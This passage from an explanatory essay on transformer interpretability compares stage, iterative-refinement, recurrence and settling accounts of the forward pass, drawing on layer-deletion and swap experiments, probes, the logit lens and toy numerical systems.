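# Stages or recurrence: how to describe the computation inside a transformer

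## The forward pass, and what stage, recurrent and settling mean

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image models. It turns an input into an output by running it once through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. Researchers call this a forward pass. The code specifies every arithmetic operation but not how the work is organised, because training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that each layer applies.

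Some researchers describe the forward pass as a sequence of stages, with early layers doing one job and late layers another. Others describe it as a single operation that the network applies repeatedly, a running guess that every layer improves, or a state that settles towards a stable point. One network can fit several of these descriptions at once because they are about different things, though some of them do conflict in their strongest forms. Telling them apart requires exact definitions, and those require some detail about what a layer does.

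### What one layer does

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its embedding table. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers. Three years later, GPT-3 had 96 layers. An image model starts from patches of the picture instead of words and otherwise works in much the same way.

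Each token has its own vector, and every layer adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless a layer in between subtracts it.

The first of a layer's two parts is attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query vector for the token it is updating, and a key vector and a value vector for every token it may draw on. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors. The formula for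 all tokens together is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Each layer runs several such heads in parallel (eight in the original model). In a model that generates text, a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (the original transformer replaces negative entries with zero), and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length.

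Write h(l) for the residual stream on arrival at layer l. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the layer in four steps:

a(l) = Attention_l(Norm(h(l)))

ĥ(l) = h(l) + a(l)

m(l) = MLP_l(Norm(ĥ(l)))

h(l+1) = ĥ(l) + m(l)

Norm rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Putting the second line into the fourth gives the short form:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

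A layer therefore contributes h(l+1) − h(l), the stream after it minus the stream before it. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Summing the short form over all layers gives the final state as the embedding plus every layer's contributions. This sum doesn't show whether the layers contribute independently. Each a(l) and m(l) is a function of h(l), so a change to an early contribution can change all the later ones.

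The equation also describes only one design. Vaswani's team normalised after each addition, which rescales the whole stream, so the stream is no longer a plain sum. Most current models in this literature normalise only the input to each part, as in the four steps above. In the Pythia models, the MLP works directly from h(l) and runs alongside attention, rather than after it as in most other families.

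### A stack without a loop

Vaswani and colleagues describe their network as a stack of "identical layers". The layers have the same form, but each has its own parameters. An ordinary transformer therefore computes a composition of different functions, f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, and every input goes through each function once, in the same order. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) contrasts this with a recursive network, which gets its depth by applying one learned transformation repeatedly, h(t+1) = f(h(t)).

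An ordinary forward pass has no loop in its wiring diagram, but the computation could still be recurrent. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes an old construction that unrolls a recurrent network by drawing a fresh copy of it for every time step. The result is a feedforward stack whose layers all have the same weights, and it computes exactly what the loop computed. In a trained transformer, the layers were free to learn different functions, and it is an open question whether they ended up doing the same thing, different things, or something in between.

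If the layer number is treated as time, a transformer is what dynamical systems theory calls a non-autonomous system, meaning that its update rule depends on the step number as well as on the state. Farid (2026) makes this point in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* because many familiar results about fixed points and stability assume that the rule stays the same. Depth recurrence is the special case in which the same rule applies at every step.

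Without a loop, information within a forward pass moves only from shallow layers to deep ones. Mozer's group illustrates this with a story about a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Suppose the vector for "bank" comes to represent a river bank at the sixth layer. The first five layers at every later token cannot use that result, because attention draws only on vectors at the same depth.

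A result from a deep layer can still reach the shallow layers through the model's output. When a language model writes text, it picks a token from its output probabilities, appends that token to the input and runs the stack again. This return of the output to the first layer is called token feedback. It forms a loop across forward passes, and each turn of the loop runs through all the layers. Evidence about text that falls into a repeating pattern concerns this outer loop and does not by itself show whether the layers inside one pass resemble one another.

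### The accounts, defined

According to the stage account, contiguous groups of layers do different jobs in an order that matters, because the later groups depend on what the earlier groups produced. This is a stronger claim than specialisation alone, since layers could specialise in jobs that don't depend on one another.

The best-known version for language models comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), which proposes four stages. In detokenization, the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. In feature engineering, the next layers build a representation of the meaning in context but make little progress towards a prediction. From about the halfway point, prediction ensembling converts those features into candidate next tokens. In residual sharpening, the last layers remove what no longer helps. Lad's team warns that the boundaries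 are fuzzy, with more than one stage active at some depths, and that the four stages describe an average, so particular tokens may not follow them.

Iterative refinement is the claim that successive layers improve one running estimate, though not necessarily by the same operation. Testing it requires a way to extract an estimate from a middle layer and a measure of improvement. If the measure is distance to the model's own final prediction, it must reach zero at the last layer, so only how it changes along the way is informative. If the estimates are instead compared with the token that actually came next in the text, nothing guarantees improvement, so steady improvement is an informative result.

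Depth recurrence means that the same operation acts several times along the depth of the network. A clear case is the looped transformer, which runs one block of layers several times in a single forward pass. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, count each execution of a layer as one virtual layer, so running two layers eight times makes sixteen virtual layers. Because a looped transformer reuses the same weights by design, no experiment is needed to show that it is recurrent.

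In an ordinary transformer recurrence can exist only in effect, and it takes more work to say what that means. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, give an exact statement for vision transformers. Let f_ℓ(x) be the network's state after ℓ layers on an image x. Their hypothesis holds to a tolerance ε if, for every ℓ, there are k blocks B_1, …, B_k, with k much smaller than ℓ, and repeat counts n_1, …, n_k that add up to ℓ, such that

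E ‖ f_ℓ(x) − B_k^(n_k) ∘ … ∘ B_1^(n_1)(x) ‖ ≤ ε

Here B^(n) is n applications of the same block, and E is the average over natural images. In words, a few blocks, each repeated several times, reproduce the states of the original network to within ε using the same amount of computation. The states must match at the intermediate depths as well as at the end. Otherwise a substitute could do all the computation in one block, leave the states unchanged in the others, and still give the right answer.

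Settling is the movement of the state towards a point or a cycle that further steps leave nearly unchanged. A fixed point of an update F is a state x* with F(x*) = x*. A system usually approaches one because F is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together, with ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ c‖x − y‖ for some c below 1. Repeating such an update leads to the same fixed point from every starting state. If the update is linear, repeating it shrinks differences exactly when its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The definition includes cycles to cover looped models. If a loop contains three layers, the state can go round the same three points forever, with each layer producing the same vector on every pass.

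This idea is hard to apply to an ordinary transformer for two reasons. First, the layers are different functions, so a fixed point of layer 10 need not be a fixed point of layer 11. Second, the number of layers is small. Farid puts typical depths between 6 and about 100 layers and concludes that attractors, which theory defines by what happens after unlimited time, need finite-time substitutes. One can check whether the state has mostly stopped moving by layer 60, but not whether it would stay there beyond the final layer, because there are no more layers to apply.

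Recurrence and settling can each occur without the other, though they seem more closely tied in the debate. A network that adds 1 at every step is recurrent, because it repeats one operation, but it never settles. A network can also settle through four different steps, such as ones that remove 50, 20, 90 and 30 per cent of the remaining distance to 8. Each step leaves a value of 8 unchanged, and together they bring any starting value close to 8.

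Actual proposals also mix the accounts. Lad's team places iterative refinement inside its feature-building stage. Jacobs and colleagues hypothesise phases, as in a stage account, with recurrence within each phase. In the looped models that Blayney and colleagues examined, each pass through the loop often repeats a whole sequence of stages, and in most of those models the state settles into a cycle as the loop repeats. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), which studies transformers that make predictions from tables of data, calls the specialised-component and iterative views "non-competing" hypotheses.

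The stage and recurrent accounts conflict over whether the order of the layers matters. It matters in the stage account, but it cannot matter if every layer performs the same operation, because the layers are then interchangeable. A single operation can still produce visible phases, because it can behave differently in different states. For example, the rule "add 3 while the value is below 5, and from then on halve the distance to 8" produces two phases when applied at every layer. An observer would see stages in the trajectory, but swapping two layers that both contain the whole rule would change nothing.

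### The basic measuring tools

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a middle layer's output, skipping the remaining layers, to give a next-token prediction at that depth. It depends on the middle layers representing information in the same way as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens yields no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a variant that learns a separate correction for each layer.

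A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech or the right answer to a multiple-choice question, from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

Layer deletion removes a layer and passes the residual stream through unchanged, so h(l+1) = h(l). A related intervention, the adjacent swap, runs layer l+1 before layer l. Deletion measures the damage that remains after all later layers have acted on the altered state, and Rezaei Balef and colleagues caution that these layers can make up for some of the loss.

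Lad and colleagues measure the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as q gives lower probability to tokens that are likely under p. If the intact model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the damaged model gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural-log units.

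Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, whatever the vectors' lengths. Some researchers use it to compare the states after two layers, while Csordás and colleagues use it to compare a layer's contribution with the stream it joins. They read a positive value as strengthening features already present, a negative value as erasing them, and zero as writing new ones. They note that if a layer writes new features while strengthening or erasing old ones, the score will not show the new ones.

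### Three systems with one trajectory

A toy example shows what these tools can and cannot distinguish. Three systems each hold a single number instead of a transformer's long vectors. All three start at 0 and then take four steps, to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5.

System A settles by halving its distance to 8 at every step, so x becomes x + 0.5(8 − x). System B is a pipeline of different operations: add 4, multiply by 1.5, add 1, then add 0.5. System C only adds, first 4, then 2, then 1, then 0.5.

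All three systems fit the transformer's form, in which each step adds a contribution to the current state. System A adds 4 − 0.5x at every step. System B adds 4, then 0.5x, then 1, then 0.5. System C adds a different constant at each step. On the undisturbed run, all three add 4, 2, 1 and then 0.5.

The table gives the final value of each system after one change to the run.

| Change | System A (settles) | System B (pipeline) | System C (only adds) |
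|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Skip step 2 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Swap steps 1 and 2 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Repeat step 2 | 7.75 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Add 1 to the state after step 1 | 7.625 | 9 | 8.5 |

Skipping step 2 lowers System A's final value by only 0.5, although that step added 2 on the normal run, because the later steps add more when more remains to be added. Starting from 4, step 3 adds 2 instead of 1, and step 4 adds 1 instead of 0.5. Systems B and C lose the full 2, since their last two steps add the same amounts whether or not step 2 runs. So the loss from deleting a step doesn't measure what that step contributed. A small loss can mean that the step did little or that later steps made up the difference.

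A swap makes no difference to System A, because its steps are all the same, or to System C, because additions give the same total in any order. In System B, the multiplication now comes first and has no effect because it acts on 0, so the run ends at 5.5.

Repeating step 2 affects each system differently. System A moves a little closer to 8. System B multiplies by 1.5 twice, giving 4, 6, 9, 10, 10.5. System C adds 2 a second time.

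Perturbing the state also distinguishes the systems, and it shows contraction most directly. Adding 1 to the state after step 1 shifts the final value by 0.125 in System A, because three more halvings reduce it to an eighth. The shift is 1.5 in System B, where the multiplication enlarges it, and exactly 1 in System C, where no later step changes it. Four layers are too few to say much about a limit, but a perturbation shows whether differences shrink over the remaining steps.

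#### Watching the trajectory cannot separate the systems

On the undisturbed run the three systems agree at every step, so no analysis of that run can tell them apart. If the right answer is 8, the error falls from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. All three systems therefore look like iterative refinement, and a curve of logit-lens predictions approaching the final output would look the same for each. After the nudge, only System A keeps improving, with errors of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. System C overshoots and ends at 8.5, and System B ends at 9, which shows that an estimate can improve at every step of an undisturbed run without any step responding to the error.

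The shrinking steps don't prove that a system is settling either. If each system repeats its last step ten more times, System A reaches 7.9995, while the other two reach 12.5 and would keep climbing.

A real experiment uses many inputs, and different starting values would distinguish these three systems. Starting from 1, System A ends at 7.5625, System B at 9 and System C at 8.5. But suppose that the target in System A depends on the input, so that from a starting value s it halves the distance to s + 8 at every step. This is still one operation applied four times, with the original input available throughout, which designers of looped models call input injection. The new System A passes through s + 4, s + 6, s + 7 and s + 7.5, the same trajectory as System C for every possible input. No collection of undisturbed runs can distinguish these two systems, but intervening in the middle of a run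 still can.

Similarity between the states of neighbouring layers is evidence of this observational kind. Jacobs and colleagues started from matrices showing that contiguous layers of vision transformers have similar states, but they acknowledge that layers might arrive at similar representations by entirely different computations. They therefore built recurrent substitutes that reproduce the whole trajectory, which is a much harder test than similarity. But System A also matches the trajectory of System C. A good substitute shows that a recurrent computation can produce those states on those inputs, but not whether the original network would respond to a skipped or repeated layer as the substitute does.

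#### Indifference to order does not prove recurrence

Systems A and C both end at 7.5 after the swap, System A because its steps are the same operation and System C because its steps, though all different, ignore the state they receive. Finding little damage after swapping two layers therefore doesn't show that the layers do the same thing. Lad and colleagues conclude only that certain operations in the forward pass are commutative, based on the mild effect of swaps in the middle of language models, and they add that this needs further experiments.

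Skipping step 2 divides the systems differently, with A on one side and B and C on the other. A swap and a deletion together distinguish all three systems, but either one alone leaves two of them tied. The results also depend on which steps are tested. Skipping step 4 leaves every system at 7, and swapping steps 3 and 4 leaves every system at 7.5. An experimenter who tested only the second half of System B would correctly conclude that this half is a set of independent additions. Order matters only because step 2 is a multiplication. The run ends at 5.5 if steps 1 and 2 are swapped, and at 8 if steps 2 and 3 are swapped.

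Something like this may hold in real models. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B depend little on one another's output, though each still matters for the prediction. This is closer to System C than to System A. If those layers were converging on a common target, as the steps of System A do, removing one would leave the others with more to correct, and their contributions would change.

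The toy systems are easier to experiment on than a transformer, mainly because adding 4 and multiplying by 1.5 are well defined for any number. A trained layer has only received the kind of state that the layer before it produces, so after a swap or a deletion it may receive a state unlike any in its training. Heavy damage to the output can then mean that the layers do ordered jobs, as in System B, or only that the altered state was unfamiliar.

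## Evidence that layers form stages

Early evidence that transformers work in stages came from BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in missing words. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes on its layers. From lower to higher layers, the probes detected parts of speech first, then sentence structure, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran separate programs for these tasks in much the same order. Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the evidence in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and concluded that it did not establish that BERT separates these tasks by layer. Their own probe also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and it detected stronger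 regularities than those tied to depth.

Both sides relied on probes, which cannot show whether the model needs a given layer. More recent studies also use interventions, in which researchers remove or reorder layers and measure how much worse the model performs.

### Deleting and swapping layers

The four-stage hypothesis grew out of such experiments. The NeurIPS version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without retraining, language models keep 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy when researchers remove a layer or swap two neighbouring layers. Top-1 accuracy is how often the model's most probable token is the right one.

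Lad and colleagues studied sixteen models from five families, mostly on a million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text.

| Family | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B | 12, 24, 36, 48 |
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 24, 24, 32, 32 |
| Phi | 1.3B, 1.3B, 2.7B | 24, 24, 32 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 16, 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 24, 28, 36 |

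The largest of these models has 6.9 billion parameters, while GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion, so the results may not carry over to much larger networks.

To swap layers 3 and 4, the researchers ran the stack in the order 1-2-4-3-5. To delete layer 3, they ran 1-2-4-5. The two runs differ only in whether layer 3 runs after layer 4. In the middle of the network, the swap did less damage than the deletion, so layer 3 still contributes something useful when it runs late. Earlier work on vision transformers had also found that swapping layers did less damage than deleting one.

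Deleting or swapping the first layer, by contrast, ruined every model's predictions. The damaged models spread their probability thinly over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. In some models, swapping the last two layers had a similar effect, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. All sixteen models showed the same general pattern on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage).

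The range of 72 to 95 per cent cannot include the first layer, because the models do so badly without it. It also describes only one intervention at a time. If each deletion removed 5 per cent of the accuracy and the losses compounded independently, twenty deletions would leave only about 36 per cent of the original accuracy. The abstract refers to accuracy, but the plots for GPT-2 and Pythia show how often the damaged model agrees with the intact one. A damaged model can replace one wrong answer with another, which lowers agreement but not accuracy.

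Lad and colleagues infer from the first-layer result that this layer is an extension of the embedding, converting each token into a form that the later layers can process. That is plausible, but it makes the result weaker evidence for stages, because a network that repeated a single operation from layer 2 onwards would also fail if its input arrived in the wrong form.

The damage curve by itself suggests three regions, with fragile layers at the ends and a robust middle. It does not separate feature engineering from prediction ensembling, since both lie largely in the robust middle. Lad's team found blocks of layers with similar states using centred kernel alignment, which compares two layers by whether they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. But layers with similar states may do different work, so the case for four stages depends mostly on other measurements.

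### The signatures of the four stages

The main signature of detokenization is local attention. Lad and colleagues measured how much attention weight each layer places on the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and found that early layers concentrate on nearby tokens while later layers spread their attention further. To look for heads that assemble words, they also built sequences of 16 tokens, half of which ended in a single word split into four tokens, such as "refurbishments" or "circumnavigate". In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of the word to the last piece, and the last piece attends most strongly to the first. Sequences that don't end in a split word do not show this pattern.

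Feature engineering shows up less directly, as information about meaning that becomes easier to extract while the next-token prediction hardly improves. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell, in every model family. This pattern supports the hypothesis, but the plotted accuracies are low at every layer, from roughly 52 to 64 per cent on a yes-or-no task where guessing scores 50.

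In the same early and middle layers, the logit lens gives predictions with high entropy, so the probability is spread over many tokens. Around the midpoint, the entropy starts to fall steadily and the predictions move towards the model's final output. Lad and colleagues interpret this as the start of prediction ensembling.

They connect the change to individual neurons in the MLPs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying that vector by the model's output matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. For most neurons these effects are unremarkable, but some change the scores of a few tokens by a lot and leave the rest almost alone. A prediction neuron raises its few tokens, and a suppression neuron lowers them. (In statistical terms, both kinds have effects with high kurtosis, and the sign of the skew separates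 them.)

Prediction neurons first appear around the midpoint in all sixteen models. Their density peaks at about 85 per cent of the model's depth, and the sharpest fall in the divergence from the final output closely follows their rise. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15 per cent of a layer's neurons are prediction neurons and 25 per cent are suppression neurons, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2. This comparison doesn't isolate the neurons' effect, because the two families also differ in training data and design.

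To test whether the neurons work as a group, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 neurons of GPT-2 XL, one at a time and in groups, to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing", given 24 tokens of context. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and probes on them did about as well as the model itself. Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than the model or any single neuron, so the information is spread over several neurons. The model may not combine these neurons as the probes do, because the researchers trained the probes for this one task, while the model has to choose among all tokens.

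Three changes mark the last stage. Suppression neurons come to outnumber prediction neurons near the output, the entropy falls further, and the MLPs add longer vectors to the residual stream, with vector length peaking in the final layers of all sixteen models. Lad and colleagues also ran each of five consecutive layers twice, in an order such as 5-5-6-6-7-7-8-8-9-9. Doing this in the second half of a model made its predictions lower in entropy than the intact model's. Repeating layers at 80 to 90 per cent of the depth also improved benchmark results, which were plotted for three Qwen models on HellaSwag.

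Extra sharpening would explain this result, but so would iterative refinement. If late layers push an estimate towards a target, applying them again should push it further, as it did for System A in the toy example. The experiment shows that late layers can do useful work on states they have already processed, but not whether they do so as a distinct stage.

The NeurIPS abstract of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* renames this stage residual calibration. Sharpening always makes a prediction more confident, whereas calibration matches confidence to accuracy, which can mean making the prediction less confident. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) found separate evidence for calibration in several models answering MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The upper layers adjusted the models' confidence after the predicted answer had become certain. This supports a distinct role for the late layers,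 though the evidence comes from exam questions rather than ordinary text.

The evidence for the midpoint transition is weakened because the logit lens and both definitions of special neurons use the same output matrix. If a middle layer holds a good prediction in a form that this matrix does not decode, the lens misses it, and the neurons that wrote it do not count as prediction neurons. The change at the midpoint could therefore mark the depth at which the output matrix can decode predictions that the model began forming earlier.

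### Detokenization from the weights alone

Detokenization is the stage whose mechanism is known in the most detail. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, after finding neurons in early layers that responded to words such as "Libertarian" even though the model received them as several tokens. Most later studies ran models on chosen inputs, but *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) analyzed GPT-2's weights without running the model.

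This is possible in the first layer because its input is simple. GPT-2 represents token i as the sum of a word vector e_i and a position vector p_i. Normalisation then divides the sum by its standard deviation, σ_i. (It also applies some linear steps, which the analysis moves into the attention weights.) For a given head, let W be the product of its query and key matrices, and let b be the contribution of its query bias. The score that decides how much token i attends to an earlier token j is

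s(i,j) = (e_i W e_jᵀ + p_i W p_jᵀ + p_i W e_jᵀ + e_i W p_jᵀ)/(σ_i σ_j) + (b e_jᵀ + b p_jᵀ)/σ_j

The key bias does not appear because it adds the same amount to the score of every candidate j, and adding a constant to all the inputs of a softmax does not change its output.

The first of the six terms, e_i W e_jᵀ, compares two tokens regardless of position. Kamoda and colleagues held the current token fixed and ranked the whole vocabulary by this term. When the current token is "iens", the top candidate in head 7 is "sap", which completes "sapiens", and the next is "Al", which completes "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top candidates in the same head are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". In head 4, the best match for "tarian" is "Liber".

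They then scored all twelve heads by how well the term separates tokens that combine with the current one from tokens that don't. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen partner outranks a randomly chosen non-partner. Random ranking would score 0.5. Head 7 scores 0.88 and head 11 scores 0.81, while heads 1, 5, 8 and 9 fall below 0.5. The term therefore identifies partners in only some of the layer's heads.

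The head must account for distance as well as affinity between words, because "Peter" may be three paragraphs away from "Jackson". It does this through the two terms that depend only on position. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's learned position vectors contain one component that acts like a steady penalty on distance and another shaped like a wave. Together these components favour nearby tokens whatever the words are, so the head attends to related words that are also close.

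This fits the detokenization hypothesis well, and the researchers had no chance to pick convenient prompts. The result also corrects Lad and colleagues' description of the first layer as a function of the current token only, because in GPT-2 that layer's heads already favour the other half of a split word.

However, the method's six terms apply only in the first layer, because the input to later layers is no longer a plain sum of a word vector and a position vector. They also don't apply to newer model families such as Llama and Qwen, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys instead of adding position vectors. In addition, an attention score shows where a head draws information from, but not whether the head's output represents the word's meaning. Kamoda and colleagues review other work on this question, including experiments that tried to recover the original pieces of a word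 from a single vector in the middle of the network.

Calling this work a stage also requires that early layers do more of it than later layers, and that later layers depend on it. The local-attention curves support the first requirement. The evidence for the second is the damage from removing the first layer, which is ambiguous, as described earlier.

### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) divide the stack differently in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. They propose that early layers mix information broadly across tokens, middle layers compute on a compressed representation with little mixing, and late layers selectively refine it. They attribute all three stages to massive activations, which are entries in a token's vector that grow far larger than the rest. These typically occur at the first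 token of the text.

Massive activations occur together with attention sinks. A sink is a token, again usually the first, that receives much of a head's attention regardless of the token's meaning. Since attention weights sum to one, a head that gives most of its weight to the sink has little left for moving information between the other tokens. This accounts for the limited mixing in the middle layers.

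The link with compression comes from linear algebra. Stacking the vectors of all the tokens in a text gives a matrix, whose singular values measure how strongly it extends in each of its main directions. Dividing each squared singular value by the sum of the squares gives shares p_1, p_2 and so on that add up to one. Their entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, is high when the vectors spread over many directions and low when one direction dominates.

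A single very long vector can make the whole matrix look almost one-dimensional. Suppose the first token's vector has squared length M and the squared lengths of all the others add up to R. The largest share is then at least M/(M + R). In a text of 100 tokens where the first vector has length 100 and the other 99 have length 1, M is 10,000 and R is 99, so the largest share is at least 0.99. The entropy is then at most about 0.10 in natural-log units, compared with a maximum of about 4.6 for 100 equal shares.

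Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, they found that compression and attention sinks appear together, at the depth where the first token's vector becomes extreme. When they ablated these massive activations, the results agreed with the theory. They also used the scheme to explain why middle layers often give the best vectors for tasks such as search and classification, while generating text benefits from the full depth.

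This evidence covers much larger models than the four-stage work, and it identifies a cause that researchers can remove. But the word "compression" can mislead. In the worked example, the entropy can collapse without any change to the other 99 vectors, and every layer normalises each token separately before using it, so the drop in entropy does not show that those tokens have lost information.

Another line of work describes the middle layers in nearly opposite terms. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises a study by Emily Cheng and colleagues of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points when the coordinates can follow its curves. Across five models with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the intrinsic dimension was only on the order of ten, and it peaked in the middle layers. Near the peak, surface features of the text became harder to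 recover, while syntax and meaning became easier to recover. Better models had earlier and higher peaks. The peak was absent in untrained models and on random text, which rules out the architecture alone as the cause.

Both findings can be true. Matrix entropy weights directions by squared length, so a single huge vector dominates it. Estimates of intrinsic dimension compare distances between near neighbours, so one distant outlier hardly affects them. Middle layers can therefore count as compressed on one measure and expanded on the other. Both measures show a change in the middle layers, but they don't support calling that stage "compression" or "expansion", and neither identifies which operation the layers perform.

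Some evidence locates a particular function at a particular depth. Kowshik and Loftus describe *Competition of Mechanisms*, which gave models prompts that contradicted a known fact and tracked whether their answers followed the fact or the prompt. Later layers determined the outcome, and early layers had almost no influence on it. Within the later layers, a few attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Strengthening two attention weights in GPT-2 small, or three in Pythia 6.9B, raised factual recall from 4 to 50 per cent. A function can thus be located in certain layers because a few heads there perform it, while the rest of those layers do something else.

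### Stages that tolerate reordering

In the models that Lad and colleagues tested, swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of the stack does little harm, which makes it hard to maintain that every layer needs the finished output of the one before it. But adjacent swaps barely test the stage account, which concerns the order of whole groups of layers. A model with 32 layers has 31 neighbouring pairs, and if it has four stages, only three of those pairs cross a boundary. If the boundaries are as fuzzy as Lad's team believes, even those three swaps may change little. Moving a whole group, for instance by running the third quarter of the stack before the second, would test the order of stages much more directly.

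The finding that swaps hurt less than deletions also has a mundane explanation. Suppose that layer A adds a(h) to the state h and that layer B adds b(h). Running A and then B gives

h + a(h) + b(h + a(h))

and running B first gives

h + b(h) + a(h + b(h)).

Both totals include a(h) and b(h), at least approximately. They differ only in how much each layer's contribution changes when the other layer acts first. Deleting A removes a(h) entirely. If each layer changes the state only slightly, and slight changes to the state only slightly change what the layers add, then swapping the layers must change the total less than deleting A does.

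Suppose layer A adds a tenth of the current value and layer B always adds 0.1. Starting from 1, running A then B gives 1.2, and running B then A gives 1.21. Deleting A gives 1.1. Swapping the layers therefore changes the result by only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for deleting A, even though the layers perform different operations and their order matters. Mild damage from swapping neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence that their order is irrelevant to what they compute.

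Lad and colleagues made a more informative comparison in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They measured how moving the swapped layers changed what each component writes to the stream. In the feature-engineering region, an MLP that moved one place earlier wrote something closer to the usual output of the MLP it replaced than to its own. Its contribution depended on its position, as in System A of the toy example. From about the midpoint on, MLPs kept writing much what they normally write, which had almost nothing in common with their neighbours' output. This is closer to System C.

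This is some of the best evidence for a transition at the midpoint, because the comparison does not use the output matrix and so avoids the weakness of the logit lens. It also suggests that the two halves differ in how their layers relate to one another as well as in what they produce. But the evidence comes from two models, and in the second half the attention heads became more alike in GPT-2 XL but unrelated in Pythia.

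### An ensemble of short paths

A competing explanation of the robustness does not involve stages. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie studied image networks whose layers also add to a running state. At each layer, information can go through the layer or bypass it along the residual connection. Three layers give eight paths: one that bypasses every layer, three through a single layer, three through two layers, and one through all three. A stack of L layers has 2^L paths, which pass through L/2 layers on average.

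Deleting a layer removes the half of the paths that go through it. Swapping two neighbouring layers removes no paths and alters only the quarter that go through both. This count is exact only for linear layers, because a nonlinear layer acts on the sum of its inputs rather than on each path separately, but it gives a simple reason why deleting a layer damages a language model more than swapping two neighbours.

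Veit and colleagues tested the idea by deleting layers. Removing one from a residual network usually did little harm, but removing one from an older network without bypass connections reduced its performance to chance. They also traced the training signal through a 110-layer residual network and found that most of it came from paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

Lad and colleagues offer a similar explanation for language models. They say the residual stream lets training build shallow sub-networks that work in parallel, and that it also supports self-repair, where later layers correct for damage. As with Systems C and A, the difference is whether later layers change what they write after a deletion. The results of Csordás and colleagues point towards parallel contributions in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

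A model can behave as an ensemble of short paths and still have stages. A path through ten of a model's 48 layers could still use an early layer to assemble words, several middle layers to build up meaning, and a late one to raise the right token. If each stage contains many layers that can stand in for one another, losing any one of them does little damage, even though losing the whole stage would be disastrous. Deleting single layers can't reveal that difference, but an experiment could compare removing a band of adjacent layers with removing the same number scattered across the stack. The ensemble account alone gives no reason to expect different results, because both removals leave the same number of paths, while the stage account predicts that removing the band does more damage.

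## Layers as repeated refinement of one estimate

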